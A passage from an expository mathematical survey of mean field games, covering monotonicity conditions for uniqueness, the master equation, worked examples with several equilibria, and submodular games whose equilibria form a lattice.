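and that $G$ satisfies the same inequality. Multiplying out the integral gives an interpretation. Take two populations, distributed as $m$ and $m'$, and add up their average costs. The total is at least as high when each population faces its own distribution as when each faces the other's. Players therefore do better away from their own crowd.

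The game with two roads satisfies the condition. If the share of drivers on road A changes from $q$ to $p$, the cost of A changes by $2(p-q)$ and the cost of B by $-(p-q)$, so the integral is $2(p-q)^2+(p-q)^2=3(p-q)^2$. The condition fails for drivers who meet at random on a narrow road and must swerve to the same side. If a share $p$ swerves right, swerving right costs $5(1-p)$ on average and swerving left costs $1+4p$, so the integral is $-9(p-q)^2$.

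Cardaliaguet and colleagues give a large class of examples in continuous space. Let $\rho$ be a smooth, even bump function, so that the convolution $\rho\star m$ is a smoothed population density, and let

$$F(x,m)=\int\Phi\big(z,(\rho\star m)(z)\big)\,\rho(x-z)\,dz,$$

where $\Phi$ is non-decreasing in its second argument. The integral in the condition then becomes

$$\int\big(\Phi(z,\rho\star m)-\Phi(z,\rho\star m')\big)\big(\rho\star m-\rho\star m'\big)\,dz,$$

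which is non-negative because the two factors never have opposite signs.

In the target game, $G(x,m)=(x-h(a))^2/2$, where $a$ is the mean of $m$. If $b$ is the mean of $m'$, the terms without $x$ drop out and the integral equals $-(h(a)-h(b))(a-b)$. The condition therefore holds if $h$ is decreasing and fails if $h$ is increasing. A decreasing $h$ moves the target left when the population moves right. Then $\varphi$ is also decreasing, so there is only one equilibrium, whatever the horizon.

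### The uniqueness proof

Suppose that $(u^1,m^1)$ and $(u^2,m^2)$ both solve the mean field game equations with the same initial distribution $\lambda$. Lasry and Lions test the equations for $u^1$ and $u^2$ against $m^1-m^2$, and the equations for $m^1$ and $m^2$ against $u^1-u^2$.

1. Subtract the two Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equations, multiply by $m^1-m^2$ and integrate over space.
2. Subtract the two Fokker-Planck equations, multiply by $u^1-u^2$ and integrate over space.
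3. Add the results. After integration by parts, the Laplacians cancel.

What remains is

$$\frac{d}{dt}\int(u^1-u^2)(m^1-m^2)\,dx=-\int\big(F(x,m^1)-F(x,m^2)\big)(m^1-m^2)\,dx-\int m^1E(Du^1,Du^2)\,dx-\int m^2E(Du^2,Du^1)\,dx,$$

where

$$E(p,q)=H(x,q)-H(x,p)-D_pH(x,p)\cdot(q-p)$$

is the height of $H$ at $q$ above its tangent plane at $p$. Since $H$ is convex in $p$, $E$ is never negative, and for $H=|p|^2/2$ it is $|q-p|^2/2$. By monotonicity of $F$, the right-hand side is at most zero, so the integral on the left cannot increase over time.

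At time 0, the integral is zero because both populations start from $\lambda$. At time $T$, it equals $\int(G(x,m^1(T))-G(x,m^2(T)))(m^1-m^2)(T,dx)$, which is non-negative by monotonicity of $G$. Since the integral never increases, it must be zero throughout, so every term on the right vanishes.

If $H$ is strictly convex, it follows that $Du^1=Du^2$ wherever either population has players. Both populations start from the same distribution and use the same controls, so $m^1=m^2$. Then $u^1$ and $u^2$ solve the same Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation with the same terminal cost, so they are equal.

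The integrations by parts require a smooth value function, which noise usually provides. Suppose there is no noise, all players start at 0, the running cost of control $a$ is $a^2/2$, and the terminal cost is $(|x|-1)^2$. The terminal cost does not depend on the population, so the Lasry-Lions condition holds with equality. But moving left and moving right are equally good, so any split of the population between them is an equilibrium. *On monotonicity conditions for Mean Field Games* (Graber and Mészáros, 2022) describes this as a general limitation, since the Lasry-Lions condition typically determines the value function, but a value function with kinks may be compatible with several flows.

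### Displacement monotonicity

The Lasry-Lions condition compares the costs of two populations at fixed places. Displacement monotonicity compares what happens to individual players as they move from one population to the other. It requires

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(D_xG(X,m)-D_xG(X',m')\big)\cdot(X-X')\Big]\ge0$$

for every pair of random variables $X$ and $X'$ with distributions $m$ and $m'$, however they depend on each other. When steering costs $|a|^2/2$, $F$ has to satisfy the same inequality. Gangbo, Mészáros and colleagues (2021), in *Mean Field Games Master Equations with Non-separable Hamiltonians and Displacement Monotonicity*, trace its use in mean field games to Ahuja, who called an essentially equivalent condition weak monotonicity.

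In the target game, $D_xG(x,m)=x-h(a)$, so the left-hand side is

$$\mathbb{E}|X-X'|^2-(h(a)-h(b))(a-b).$$

If $X$ and $X'$ have means $a$ and $b$, then $\mathbb{E}|X-X'|^2$ is at least $(a-b)^2$, with equality when $X$ and $X'$ differ by a constant. The condition therefore holds exactly when the slope of $h$ never exceeds 1. The slope of $\varphi$ is then at most $T/(1+T)$, which is less than 1, so the equilibrium is unique for every $T$. The example $h(m)=1+m/2$ satisfies this condition but violates the Lasry-Lions condition.

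Neither condition implies the other. As Gangbo and colleagues show, displacement monotonicity forces the cost to be convex in $x$, whereas the Lasry-Lions condition doesn't restrict the part of the cost that depends on $x$ alone. Conversely, if the second derivatives of $G$ are bounded, adding a large enough multiple of $|x|^2$ makes $G$ displacement monotone without affecting whether it satisfies the Lasry-Lions condition.

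The uniqueness proof follows a player through both equilibria. Let $X^1_t$ and $X^2_t$ be the player's positions in the two equilibria, with the same starting point and the same noise, and let $Y^i_t=Du^i(t,X^i_t)$. If steering costs $|a|^2/2$, the player moves at velocity $-Y^i_t$. Differentiating the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation in $x$ shows that $Y^i_t$ changes at an expected rate of $-D_xF(X^i_t,m^i(t))$. Hence

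$$\frac{d}{dt}\mathbb{E}\big[(X^1-X^2)\cdot(Y^1-Y^2)\big]=-\mathbb{E}|Y^1-Y^2|^2-\mathbb{E}\Big[(X^1-X^2)\cdot\big(D_xF(X^1,m^1)-D_xF(X^2,m^2)\big)\Big].$$

The right-hand side is at most $-\mathbb{E}|Y^1-Y^2|^2$. The expectation on the left is zero at time 0, and the condition on $G$ makes it non-negative at time $T$. So $Y^1=Y^2$ throughout, and the two paths coincide.

This argument does not rely on noise to smooth the value function. *Mean Field Games systems under displacement monotonicity* (2021) extends the result to a general class of Hamiltonians over any time horizon and allows the individual noise to vanish.

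Graber and Mészáros add two more conditions. One concerns games where players react to the population only through a summary of it, such as an average. They show that none of the four conditions implies another, and they expect that there are more.

### Short horizons and strong interaction

Uniqueness also holds without monotonicity if the game is short enough. A small change in players' expectations changes their controls only a little, and over a short time this has little effect on where they finish. In the target game with $h(m)=2\tanh(2m)$, the slope of $h$ is at most 4, so the slope of $\varphi$ is at most $4T/(1+T)$. This is less than 1 if $T<1/3$, so there is only one equilibrium. At $T=1/3$, the slope reaches 1 only at $m=0$, so the equilibrium is still unique.

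The argument breaks down if a small change in expectations can change controls a lot. *Mean field game value multifunction* (Averboukh and Mayorga, 2026) reviews the results of Bardi and Fischer, who proved uniqueness on short horizons for smooth Hamiltonians but found games with two equilibria on every horizon, however short, when the Hamiltonian has a kink at the origin. The Hamiltonian has such a kink when players choose a velocity between $-1$ and $1$ at no cost.

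Averboukh and Mayorga also measure how strong the interaction must be to produce several equilibria. In their game on a circle, the terminal cost gives at least two equilibria whenever more than $\varepsilon$ remains until time $T$, and its required Lipschitz constant grows like $1/\varepsilon$. The target game behaves similarly, since the slope of $\varphi$ exceeds 1 only where the slope of $h$ exceeds $1+1/T$.

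Very strong interaction can restore uniqueness. *Mean Field Game Master Equations with Anti-monotonicity Conditions* (Mou and Zhang, 2022) starts from the fact that a function on the line has exactly one fixed point if its slope is everywhere at least $1+\varepsilon$. For example, let $h(m)=3m$ and $T=1$, so that $\varphi$ has slope $3/2$. The equilibrium condition $m=(m_0+3m)/2$ has the single solution $m=-m_0$. If everyone starts at 1, they must expect a final mean of $-1$, which puts the target at $-3$ and brings the mean to $-1$. Players are unlikely to find this equilibrium by trial and error, because an expectation of $-1.1$ produces a mean of $-1.15$, which is further from the equilibrium.

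### The value as a function of the distribution

Suppose there is exactly one equilibrium from every starting time $t$ and every distribution $m$. The value of a player at $x$ is then a function $U(t,x,m)$.

This function is time-consistent. If the population follows the equilibrium flow $m(\cdot)$ until a later time $r$, the rest of the flow is an equilibrium of the game that starts at $r$ from $m(r)$. Since that game has only one equilibrium, $u(r,x)=U(r,x,m(r))$. The dynamic programming principle therefore holds with $U(r,\cdot,m(r))$ as the terminal cost at time $r$. In his lectures at the Collège de France, Lions used this principle to derive an equation for $U$, the master equation.

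The equation contains a derivative with respect to a distribution. Cardaliaguet and colleagues define it in two stages. For a function $V$ of distributions, $\delta V/\delta m$ is the function that satisfies

$$\lim_{\theta\to0^+}\frac{V((1-\theta)m+\theta m')-V(m)}{\theta}=\int\frac{\delta V}{\delta m}(m,y)\,(m'-m)(dy)$$

for all $m'$. Up to a constant, it measures the effect of adding a little mass at $y$. The derivative

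$$D_mV(m,y)=D_y\frac{\delta V}{\delta m}(m,y)$$

measures the effect of moving the players who are already at $y$. If every player at $y$ moves by a small displacement $\varepsilon\phi(y)$, then $V$ changes by about $\varepsilon\int D_mV(m,y)\cdot\phi(y)\,m(dy)$. For example, if $V(m)=f(a)$, where $a$ is the mean of $m$, then $\delta V/\delta m=f'(a)\,y$ and $D_mV=f'(a)$. The derivative is the same for all $y$ because it makes no difference to the mean which players move.

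If there is no common noise, the master equation is

$$-\partial_tU-\frac{s^2}{2}\Delta_xU+H(x,D_xU)-\frac{s^2}{2}\int\mathrm{div}_y\big[D_mU\big](t,x,m,y)\,m(dy)+\int D_mU(t,x,m,y)\cdot D_pH\big(y,D_xU(t,y,m)\big)\,m(dy)=F(x,m),$$

with $U(T,x,m)=G(x,m)$. The first three terms and the right-hand side are the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation of a player at $x$. The two integrals account for changes in the population. Other players spread out because of their individual noise, which gives the integral with the divergence. They also steer, and a player at $y$ moves at velocity $-D_pH(y,D_xU(t,y,m))$, which gives the last integral.

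The master equation follows from differentiating $u(t,x)=U(t,x,m(t))$ with respect to time, using the Fokker-Planck equation for the change in $m(t)$, and inserting the result into the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation. Cardaliaguet and colleagues also derive it informally by substituting $U$ into the Nash system, and they later use this substitution to prove that the finite games converge.

The master equation runs only backward in time, unlike the pair of mean field game equations, but its unknown is a function on the infinite-dimensional space of distributions. Common noise, which moves the whole population at random, adds terms with a second derivative in $m$ and a mixed derivative in $x$ and $m$.

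### The master equation of the target game

In the target game, the infinite-dimensional equation reduces to one in two variables. Let $\tau=T-t$ be the time remaining, and let $Y(t,a)$ be the target that players correctly expect when the population's mean at time $t$ is $a$. By the formula for the value from the first section,

$$U(t,x,m)=\frac{(x-Y(t,a))^2}{2(1+\tau)}+\frac{s^2}{2}\ln(1+\tau).$$

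Substituting this into the master equation leaves

$$\partial_tY+\frac{Y-a}{1+\tau}\,\partial_aY=0,\qquad Y(T,a)=h(a).$$

The factor $(Y-a)/(1+\tau)$ is the velocity of the population's mean in equilibrium, so the expected target stays constant as the mean moves. *On some mean field games and master equations* by Graber and Mészáros derives transport equations of this kind for games without noise in which players interact only at the final time.

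The solution satisfies $Y=h(M)$, where $M=(a+\tau Y)/(1+\tau)$ is the final mean. Differentiating with respect to $a$ gives

$$\partial_aY=\frac{h'(M)}{1+\tau-\tau h'(M)}.$$

If $h'\le1$, the denominator is at least 1, so $Y$ is never steeper than $h$. If $h$ is smooth, the equation therefore has a smooth solution on any horizon under either monotonicity condition. For $h(m)=2\tanh(2m)$, the slope at $a=0$ is $4/(1-3\tau)$, which becomes infinite when the remaining time reaches $1/3$.

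The formula also shows that a unique equilibrium from time 0 does not guarantee a smooth solution on $[0,T]$, because the games that start at later times must be well behaved too. With $h(m)=3m$, the game has one equilibrium for every horizon longer than $1/2$. But the slope of $Y$ is $3/(1-2\tau)$, so the solution breaks down when $1/2$ unit of time remains.

### When the master equation has a solution

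If the data are smooth, the master equation has a unique classical solution on a short enough horizon, with or without noise. In a classical solution, all the derivatives in the equation exist and are continuous. Gangbo and colleagues extend this solution to longer horizons in three steps.

1. Show that $U(t,\cdot,\cdot)$ inherits the monotonicity of the terminal cost at every earlier time.
2. Deduce a bound, valid for all times, on how fast $U$ can change with $m$.
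3. Solve the equation backwards over short intervals, whose length depends only on this bound, until time 0.

The target game illustrates these steps. If $h'\le0$ everywhere, then $\partial_aY\le0$, and if $h'\le1$ everywhere, then $\partial_aY\le1$. In both cases, $Y$ is never steeper than $h$.

Cardaliaguet and colleagues proved the first global result that includes common noise. They assume that players move on a torus, each with individual noise, that $F$ and $G$ are smooth and satisfy the Lasry-Lions condition, and that $H$ is smooth, strictly convex and Lipschitz. They construct $U$ from the solutions of the mean field game equations and use monotonicity to show that it is differentiable in $m$. The Lipschitz assumption excludes $H=|p|^2/2$, but they point out that without common noise a uniform bound on the slope of $u$ would be enough.

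Their Hamiltonian is separable, meaning that the population's effect on a player's running cost does not depend on the player's control. This rules out congestion, where moving is harder in a crowd. Gangbo and colleagues proved the first global well-posedness theorem for Hamiltonians that need not be separable. They kept the individual noise but replaced the Lasry-Lions condition with displacement monotonicity, including a version for $H$ itself. Bansil, Mészáros and Mou (2023), in *Global Well-Posedness of Displacement Monotone Degenerate Mean Field Games Master Equations*, then removed the individual noise. They note that the Lasry-Lions condition alone would generally not be enough without that noise.

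Mou and Zhang's theorem covers games that violate both conditions. Typically, the terminal cost is concave in $x$, and the mixed derivative $\partial_{xp}H$ is positive and large compared with $\partial_{pp}H$ and with the population's influence on $H$. Since players move at velocity $-\partial_pH$, the large mixed derivative produces a strong drift that pulls them together. The target game has no such drift, so $h(m)=3m$ is not a counterexample to the theorem. Bansil and Mészáros (2024), in *Hidden monotonicity and canonical transformations for mean field games and master equations*, recover this kind of result by a change of variables. A game that is not monotone in position and the slope of the value function may be monotone in suitable combinations of the two.

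Recent work extends the theory to games in which players react to one another's controls as well as their positions, as traders do when prices depend on how fast everyone is selling. These games require solving an additional fixed-point problem at each moment, because players choose their controls in response to the distribution of those same controls. *The Global Well-posedness for Master Equations of Mean Field Games of Controls* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves global well-posedness under either the Lasry-Lions condition or a version of displacement monotonicity, and allows common noise. *Unconditional well-posedness of the master equation for monotone mean field games* (2026) also treats these games, and describes the problem as previously open even for weak interaction.

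For players with nonlinear dynamics and no noise, *Global well-posedness of first-order mean field games and master equations* (2026) places monotonicity conditions on the drift and costs instead of on the Hamiltonian. It allows the population to influence the drift if this influence is not too large relative to the convexity of the running cost.

In *Markov Perfect Equilibria in Discrete Finite-Player and Mean-Field Games*, Höfer, Soner and Yılmaz (2025) study a discrete-time master equation for games with finitely many states. The equation contains no derivatives, so its solutions need not be smooth. Without monotonicity, the paper proves existence and uniqueness only for short horizons and small time steps, and it gives an example of a game with one long time step and several equilibria.

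### Several equilibria

If there are several equilibria from the same $t$ and $m$, a player at $x$ can have several values, and $U$ is no longer a function. Picking one equilibrium for each distribution does not solve the problem. In the target game, a final mean $M$ can only come from the starting mean

$$a=(1+\tau)M-\tau h(M).$$

For $h(m)=2\tanh(2m)$ and $\tau>1/3$, the right-hand side rises, falls and rises again as $M$ increases. A continuous choice of $M$ as a function of $a$ would have to take every value, including different values that correspond to the same $a$, which is impossible. Any choice therefore jumps somewhere, and the derivatives in the master equation do not exist at the jump.

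Several authors have defined generalised solutions that require fewer derivatives. Bertucci's monotone solutions use the Lasry-Lions condition to avoid differentiating $U$ with respect to $m$. These solutions allow rougher data, but the condition also keeps the equilibrium unique.

Cecchin and Delarue (2022), in *Weak solutions to the master equation of potential mean field games*, do not assume a unique equilibrium. They study potential games, in which the costs $F$ and $G$ are derivatives of functions of the distribution. The minimum $\mathcal{V}(t,m)$ of a planner's corresponding total cost is well defined even if several flows attain it. Formally, differentiating $\mathcal{V}$ with respect to $m$ gives the master equation with a correction term, and Cecchin and Delarue select one solution of the corrected equation by an entropy condition, as is done for shock waves. Averboukh and Mayorga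 instead allow $U$ to have a set of values at each time and distribution.

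## Games with several equilibria and the structure of the set

With $h(m)=2\tanh(2m)$, the target game has one equilibrium if the horizon is at most $1/3$ and can have three if it is longer. In each equilibrium, the players expect the population to finish in a certain place, and each responds by going there.

### Three equilibria in the target game

Take $T=1$ and $m_0=0$. The equilibrium condition becomes

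$$m=\tanh(2m),$$

and its solutions are $0$ and about $\pm0.9575$. At each solution the target $h(m)$ is twice the final mean, so it lies at $0$ or at about $\pm1.915$. In the right-hand equilibrium, players expect a final mean of $0.9575$ and therefore a target of $1.915$. With one unit of time they cover half the distance on average, which brings the mean to $0.9575$.

A player who starts at $x$ with target $y$ has value $(x-y)^2/4+\frac{s^2}{2}\ln2$. The noise term is the same in all three equilibria, and the table omits it.

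| Starting point | Target $-1.915$ | Target $0$ | Target $1.915$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.917 | 0 | 0.917 |
| 1 | 2.124 | 0.250 | 0.209 |
| 2 | 3.832 | 1.000 | 0.002 |

A player who starts at 0 has a cost about 0.92 higher in either outer equilibrium than in the middle one. Players who start to the right of $0.9575$, halfway between the targets $0$ and $1.915$, prefer the right-hand equilibrium to the middle one. Because the starting mean is 0, the population's average cost is 0.917 higher in the outer equilibria however widely the players are spread. No player can change this alone, because a single player's choice does not move the target.

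The number of equilibria depends on the population's starting mean $m_0$. An equilibrium with final mean $M$ has starting mean $m_0 = 2M-2\tanh(2M)$. This expression falls from $0.533$ to $-0.533$ as $M$ goes from $-0.441$ to $0.441$ and rises everywhere else, so there are three equilibria if $|m_0|<0.533$, two if $|m_0|=0.533$ and one if $|m_0|$ is larger. With half a unit of time left, three equilibria exist only for means within $0.088$ of 0, and with one third of a unit left, no mean has three.

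In each equilibrium the population's mean moves at the constant velocity $h(M)-M$, so it traces a straight line in the plane of time and mean. Two equilibria from the same start give two lines that cross. *A "Trembling Hand Perfect" Equilibrium* (Graber, 2025) describes uniqueness in the same way for a class of games without noise, where players react only to a number $\sigma$ that summarises the final distribution. Like the expected target in the target game, $\sigma$ solves a transport equation. The equilibrium is unique as long as the equation's characteristics, the paths along which $\sigma$ stays constant, do not cross.

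Graber is particularly interested in cases where $\sigma$ depends discontinuously on the distribution. For instance, suppose all players start at 0 and each chooses a velocity $a_t$ to minimize $\int_0^T a_t^2/2\,dt + \sigma X_T$, where $\sigma$ is the share of players who finish to the left of 0. If they expect $\sigma=0$, they all stay at 0, so $\sigma=0$. If they expect $\sigma=1$, they all move left at speed 1 and finish at $-T$, so $\sigma=1$. Both are equilibria on every horizon, however short, because the smallest movement of the population to the left changes $\sigma$ from 0 to 1. The minimum is 0 in the first equilibrium and $-T/2$ in the second.

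### Players who follow the population's mean

In *On non-uniqueness and uniqueness of solutions in finite-horizon mean field games* (2017), Bardi and Fischer obtain several equilibria from costs that reward imitation. Their players move on a line and choose a velocity between $a<0$ and $b>0$ at no cost. The population's mean starts at 0. The running and terminal costs decrease to the right when the mean is positive and to the left when it is negative.

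Suppose all players move right at speed $b$. The mean is then $bt$, which is positive at every later time, so every cost a player will face decreases to the right. Under the same noise, a player who moves right at speed $b$ is never to the left of one who does anything else, so its cost is never higher. Moving right at full speed is therefore optimal, and the flow is an equilibrium. By the same argument, the flow in which everybody moves left at speed $a$ is also an equilibrium. Both equilibria exist for every $T$, because the argument does not use the length of the horizon. If there is no running cost, the starting mean need not be 0, as long as the population can move its mean to either side of 0 by time $T$.

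A simple example has velocities in $[-1,1]$, constant noise, no running cost and the terminal cost $-M\,X_T$, where $M$ is the population's final mean. If players expect $M>0$, they all move right, so $M=T$ and the value function at time 0 is $-Tx-T^2$. If they expect $M<0$, they all move left, so $M=-T$ and the value function at time 0 is $Tx-T^2$. If they expect $M=0$, their terminal cost is 0 whatever they do, so every flow with a final mean of 0 is an equilibrium. For example, all players may stand still, or half may move right and half left. The game therefore has infinitely many equilibria but only three value functions.

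Bardi and Fischer add a running cost $c_0\alpha^2$ for velocity $\alpha$, which introduces a threshold and removes the kink from the Hamiltonian. Players who expect a final mean $M$ now move towards its side of the line at speed $\min(|M|/2c_0,\,1)$. If the initial mean is 0, the final mean is $TM/(2c_0)$ when $|M|\le2c_0$, and otherwise $\pm T$, with the same sign as $M$.

- If $T<2c_0$, the response is always closer to 0 than the expectation, and 0 is the only equilibrium mean.
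- If $T=2c_0$, every $M$ between $-2c_0$ and $2c_0$ reproduces itself, so there are infinitely many equilibria.
- If $T>2c_0$, the equilibrium means are $0$, $T$ and $-T$.

When the starting mean is not 0 and the horizon $T$ is longer than $2c_0$, the game has three equilibria if the starting mean is less than $T-2c_0$ from 0, two if it is exactly that far, and one if it is farther. As $c_0$ shrinks to 0, the threshold $2c_0$ also falls to 0 and the Hamiltonian approaches the one with a kink.

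For $T>2c_0$, the cost to a player at 0 is $T(T-c_0)$ lower in the outer equilibria than in the middle one, because the term $-M\,X_T$ lowers the cost for players who are far out on the same side as everybody else. The ranking is reversed in the target game, where players have to travel to a target that the others have pushed away.

The construction also works for other smooth Hamiltonians, provided players move at full speed once the slope of the value function reaches some size $\delta$. The horizon must then be long enough for the population's mean to bring the slope of the terminal cost to that size.

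Bardi and Fischer also compare their examples with the Lasry-Lions condition. Suppose players choose velocities between $a$ and $b$ at no cost, with running cost $\alpha xM(t)$ and terminal cost $\beta xM(T)$, where $M(t)$ is the population's mean. If $\alpha>0$ and $\beta\ge0$, players prefer the opposite side of 0 from the population, and there is at most one equilibrium. If $\alpha\le0$ and $\beta<0$, they prefer the same side as the population, and there are two equilibria on every horizon when the starting mean is 0. The Lasry-Lions condition is therefore close to sharp within this family, although the result does not cover a positive $\alpha$ with a negative $\beta$.

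### An example on a circle

Bounded speeds and kinks are not essential. Averboukh and Mayorga construct several equilibria in a game on a circle of length 1 with quadratic steering costs, so the Hamiltonian is $p^2/2$. The example keeps payoffs, which players maximise. A player moves by $dX=w\,dt+\sqrt2\,dW$ and receives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[2\log\big(1+\theta\cos(2\pi X_T)\big)-\int_{t_0}^T\frac{w_t^2}{2}\,dt\right],\qquad \theta=f\left(2\int\cos(2\pi x)\,m(T,dx)\right).$$

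The number $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly the point 0 attracts players. The function $f$ is non-decreasing, so the attraction grows as more players finish near 0.

For a fixed $\theta$, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation for payoffs is $\partial_tu+\partial_{xx}u+\frac12(\partial_xu)^2=0$. Writing $u=2\log q$ turns it into the backward heat equation $\partial_tq+\partial_{xx}q=0$. When $\tau$ units of time remain, its solution is

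$$q(T-\tau,x)=1+e^{-4\pi^2\tau}\,\theta\cos(2\pi x).$$

When all players respond optimally, the population's density is $m=q\,n$, where $n$ solves the forward heat equation from $n(t_0)=m(t_0)/q(t_0)$. Each expected $\theta$ therefore produces exactly one final distribution. Let $B(\theta)=2\int\cos(2\pi x)\,m(T,dx)$ for that distribution. Every solution of the game corresponds to a root of the scalar equation $\theta=f(B(\theta))$.

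To get two roots from the same start, choose a starting density with two factors,

$$m(t_0,x)=\frac{\big(1+p\cos(2\pi x)\big)\big(1+r\cos(2\pi x)\big)}{1+pr/2},$$

and let $A=e^{-4\pi^2(T-t_0)}$. If players expect $\theta=p/A$, the function $q(t_0)$ is the factor with $p$, and $n(t_0)$ is the factor with $r$, up to a constant. If they expect $\theta=r/A$, the factors swap roles. The starting density is the same either way, but $q$ and $n$ evolve differently. The coefficient in $q$ grows by the factor $1/A$ until time $T$, while the coefficient in $n$ shrinks by the factor $A$.

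It remains to choose $f$ so that both expectations are correct. Write $\kappa=pr$. In both cases,

$$B(\theta)=\frac{\theta+\kappa/\theta}{1+\kappa/2},$$

which increases with $\theta$ for $\theta>\sqrt\kappa$. Averboukh and Mayorga pick two numbers $\theta_1<\theta_2$ between $\sqrt\kappa$ and 1, let $f$ invert this formula on the interval from $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$, and keep $f$ constant outside the corresponding range.

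For example, take $\kappa=0.01$, $\theta_1=0.2$, $\theta_2=0.9$ and $T-t_0\approx0.0366$, so that $A\approx0.236$. The starting density has $p\approx0.071$ and $r\approx0.141$, which corresponds to $\theta=0.3$ and $\theta=0.6$. If players expect $0.3$, then $B\approx0.332$ and $f(0.332)=0.3$. If they expect $0.6$, then $B\approx0.614$ and $f(0.614)=0.6$.

The same start has a third equilibrium at the lower end of the range of $f$. If players expect $0.2$, then $B\approx0.238$. Since $f$ equals $0.2$ up to $0.249$, the expectation is again correct.

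A player at position $x$ has value $2\log(1+\theta A\cos(2\pi x))$ at time $t_0$. In the equilibria with $\theta=0.2$, $0.3$ and $0.6$, a player at 0 receives about $0.092$, $0.137$ and $0.265$, while a player at the opposite point of the circle receives about $-0.097$, $-0.147$ and $-0.305$. The two players therefore rank these equilibria in opposite orders.

With these parameters, the same terminal payoff gives several equilibria whenever about $0.018$ to $0.056$ units of time remain, though the starting density has to change with the time remaining. Averboukh and Mayorga report that the AI system DeepSeek found the earliest version of the example. That version worked for only one starting time, because $f$ had the right values only at $\theta=0.4$ and $\theta=0.6$.

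### The order of the equilibria

In all these games, players want to go where they expect the others to be. Cecchin and Dianetti (2026), in *Convergence for Linear Quadratic Potential Mean Field Games*, note that the usual examples of non-uniqueness, including those of Bardi and Fischer, share a property of this kind called submodularity. Submodularity gives the set of equilibria a structure.

Dianetti, Ferrari and colleagues (2019), in *Submodular Mean Field Games*, define it for players on a line. A distribution $\bar m$ dominates $m$ if, for every $z$, it puts no more mass than $m$ to the left of $z$. The cost $G$ is submodular if

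$$G(\bar x,\bar m)-G(x,\bar m)\le G(\bar x,m)-G(x,m)$$

whenever $\bar x\ge x$ and $\bar m$ dominates $m$. In other words, the extra cost of being further right does not increase when the population moves right. If $G$ depends on the population only through its mean $a$ and is smooth, the condition is $\partial^2G/\partial x\,\partial a\le0$. For the target game this derivative is $-h'(a)$, so the cost is submodular if $h$ is increasing, whereas the Lasry-Lions condition requires $h$ to be decreasing.

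If one of two distributions dominates the other, submodularity gives the Lasry-Lions integral the opposite sign from the one monotonicity requires. But most pairs of distributions are not ordered this way, and neither condition is the negation of the other. A submodular game can also have only one equilibrium, as the target game with $h(m)=1+m/2$ does.

The main step is to show that the best response moves right when the population does. Suppose that a player's optimal path is $X$ against the flow $m$ and $\bar X$ against a flow $\bar m$ that dominates $m$ at every time, with the same starting point and noise. Let $X\vee\bar X$ be the higher of the two paths at each time and $X\wedge\bar X$ the lower. A player can follow the higher path by always using the control that belongs to whichever path is currently higher, and similarly for the lower one. This works because the state is one-dimensional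 and the noise does not depend on the state or the control. Writing $J(X,m)$ for the cost of a path and its control against $m$, we have

$$0\le J(X\vee\bar X,\bar m)-J(\bar X,\bar m)=J(X,\bar m)-J(X\wedge\bar X,\bar m)\le J(X,m)-J(X\wedge\bar X,m).$$

The first inequality holds because $\bar X$ is optimal against $\bar m$. The equality holds because at each moment the higher and lower paths have, between them, the same two positions and controls as $X$ and $\bar X$. The last inequality follows from submodularity. So the cost of $X\wedge\bar X$ against $m$ is at most that of $X$. If the optimal response is unique, then $X\wedge\bar X = X$, so $X$ never lies above $\bar X$.

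The existence of an equilibrium now follows from Tarski's fixed-point theorem, which requires neither continuity nor convexity. The theorem applies to complete lattices, which are ordered sets in which every subset has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. Every increasing map from a complete lattice to itself has a fixed point, and its fixed points also form a complete lattice. For example, an increasing function from $[0,1]$ to itself starts on or above the diagonal, ends on or below it, and can only jump upwards, so it must meet the diagonal.

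Dianetti and colleagues show that the flows of measures that players can generate lie in such a lattice if the players' positions satisfy a common bound. The equilibria therefore include a least and a greatest one. In the least equilibrium, the population is at every time at least as far left as in any other.

In one example, the target jumps. Players minimize the time integral of $a^2/2$, where $a$ is their speed, plus $(X_T-y)^2$, where $X_T$ is their final position. The target $y$ is 1 if the population's final mean is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. Suppose $T=1$, there is no noise, all players start at $-0.1$ and their speed is capped at 1. Each player then covers two thirds of the distance to the target. Players who expect a final mean of at least 0 aim for 1 and finish at $0.633$, while players who expect a negative mean aim for 0 and finish at $-0.033$. Both expectations are correct,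 so there are two equilibria. If the jump is reversed, so that the target is 0 when the mean is at least 0 and 1 when it is negative, players who expect a mean of at least 0 finish at $-0.033$ and players who expect a negative mean finish at $0.633$. Neither expectation is correct, so there is no equilibrium.

### Reaching the extreme equilibria

Iterating best responses finds the least and the greatest equilibrium. Dianetti and colleagues start from the lowest flow in the lattice and repeatedly replace it with the best response to it. The best-response map is increasing, so the flows never decrease, and because each equilibrium is its own best response, they never rise above any equilibrium. If the costs are continuous, the drift is linear and the controls lie in a compact set, the flows converge to the least equilibrium. Starting from the highest flow leads to the greatest equilibrium in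 the same way.

In the target game with $T=1$ and $m_0=0$, every final mean that players can produce lies between $-1$ and $1$. Starting from an expected mean of 1, the successive responses are $0.9640$, $0.9586$ and $0.9577$, and they converge to $0.9575$. Starting from $-1$, they converge to $-0.9575$. The limits differ, so the game has at least two equilibria. If the limits had been equal, the equilibrium would have been unique. The method does not find any equilibria that lie between the two limits.

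The iteration also converges from any other flow that dominates its own best response at every time, or is dominated by it at every time. In the target game, it leads to the right-hand equilibrium from any positive expected mean, to the left-hand one from any negative expected mean, and to the middle one only from exactly 0. From an expected mean of $0.1$, the successive responses are $0.197$, $0.375$, $0.636$ and $0.854$.

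Even when players have several optimal responses to a flow, the set of responses has a least and a greatest element, and both move right when the flow does. Dianetti and colleagues prove this with relaxed controls, then iterate the least response from below and the greatest from above. In Bardi and Fischer's game with free velocities, the greatest response to an expected mean of 0 is for everybody to move right, which is already the greatest equilibrium.

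The least equilibrium has the lowest cost if, for every position of the player, the costs rise when the population moves right, and the greatest equilibrium has the lowest cost if they fall. The target game satisfies neither condition, and its lowest-cost equilibrium for a player at 0 lies between the least and the greatest.

The order argument also works for some games with common noise, in which players react to the population's mean given that noise, and the equilibria again form a complete lattice. *A unifying framework for submodular mean field games* (Dianetti, Ferrari and colleagues, 2022) extends the approach to finite-state Markov chains in discrete time, to players who may move in sudden jumps or reflect off a boundary, and to players who choose when to stop.

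### How common several equilibria are

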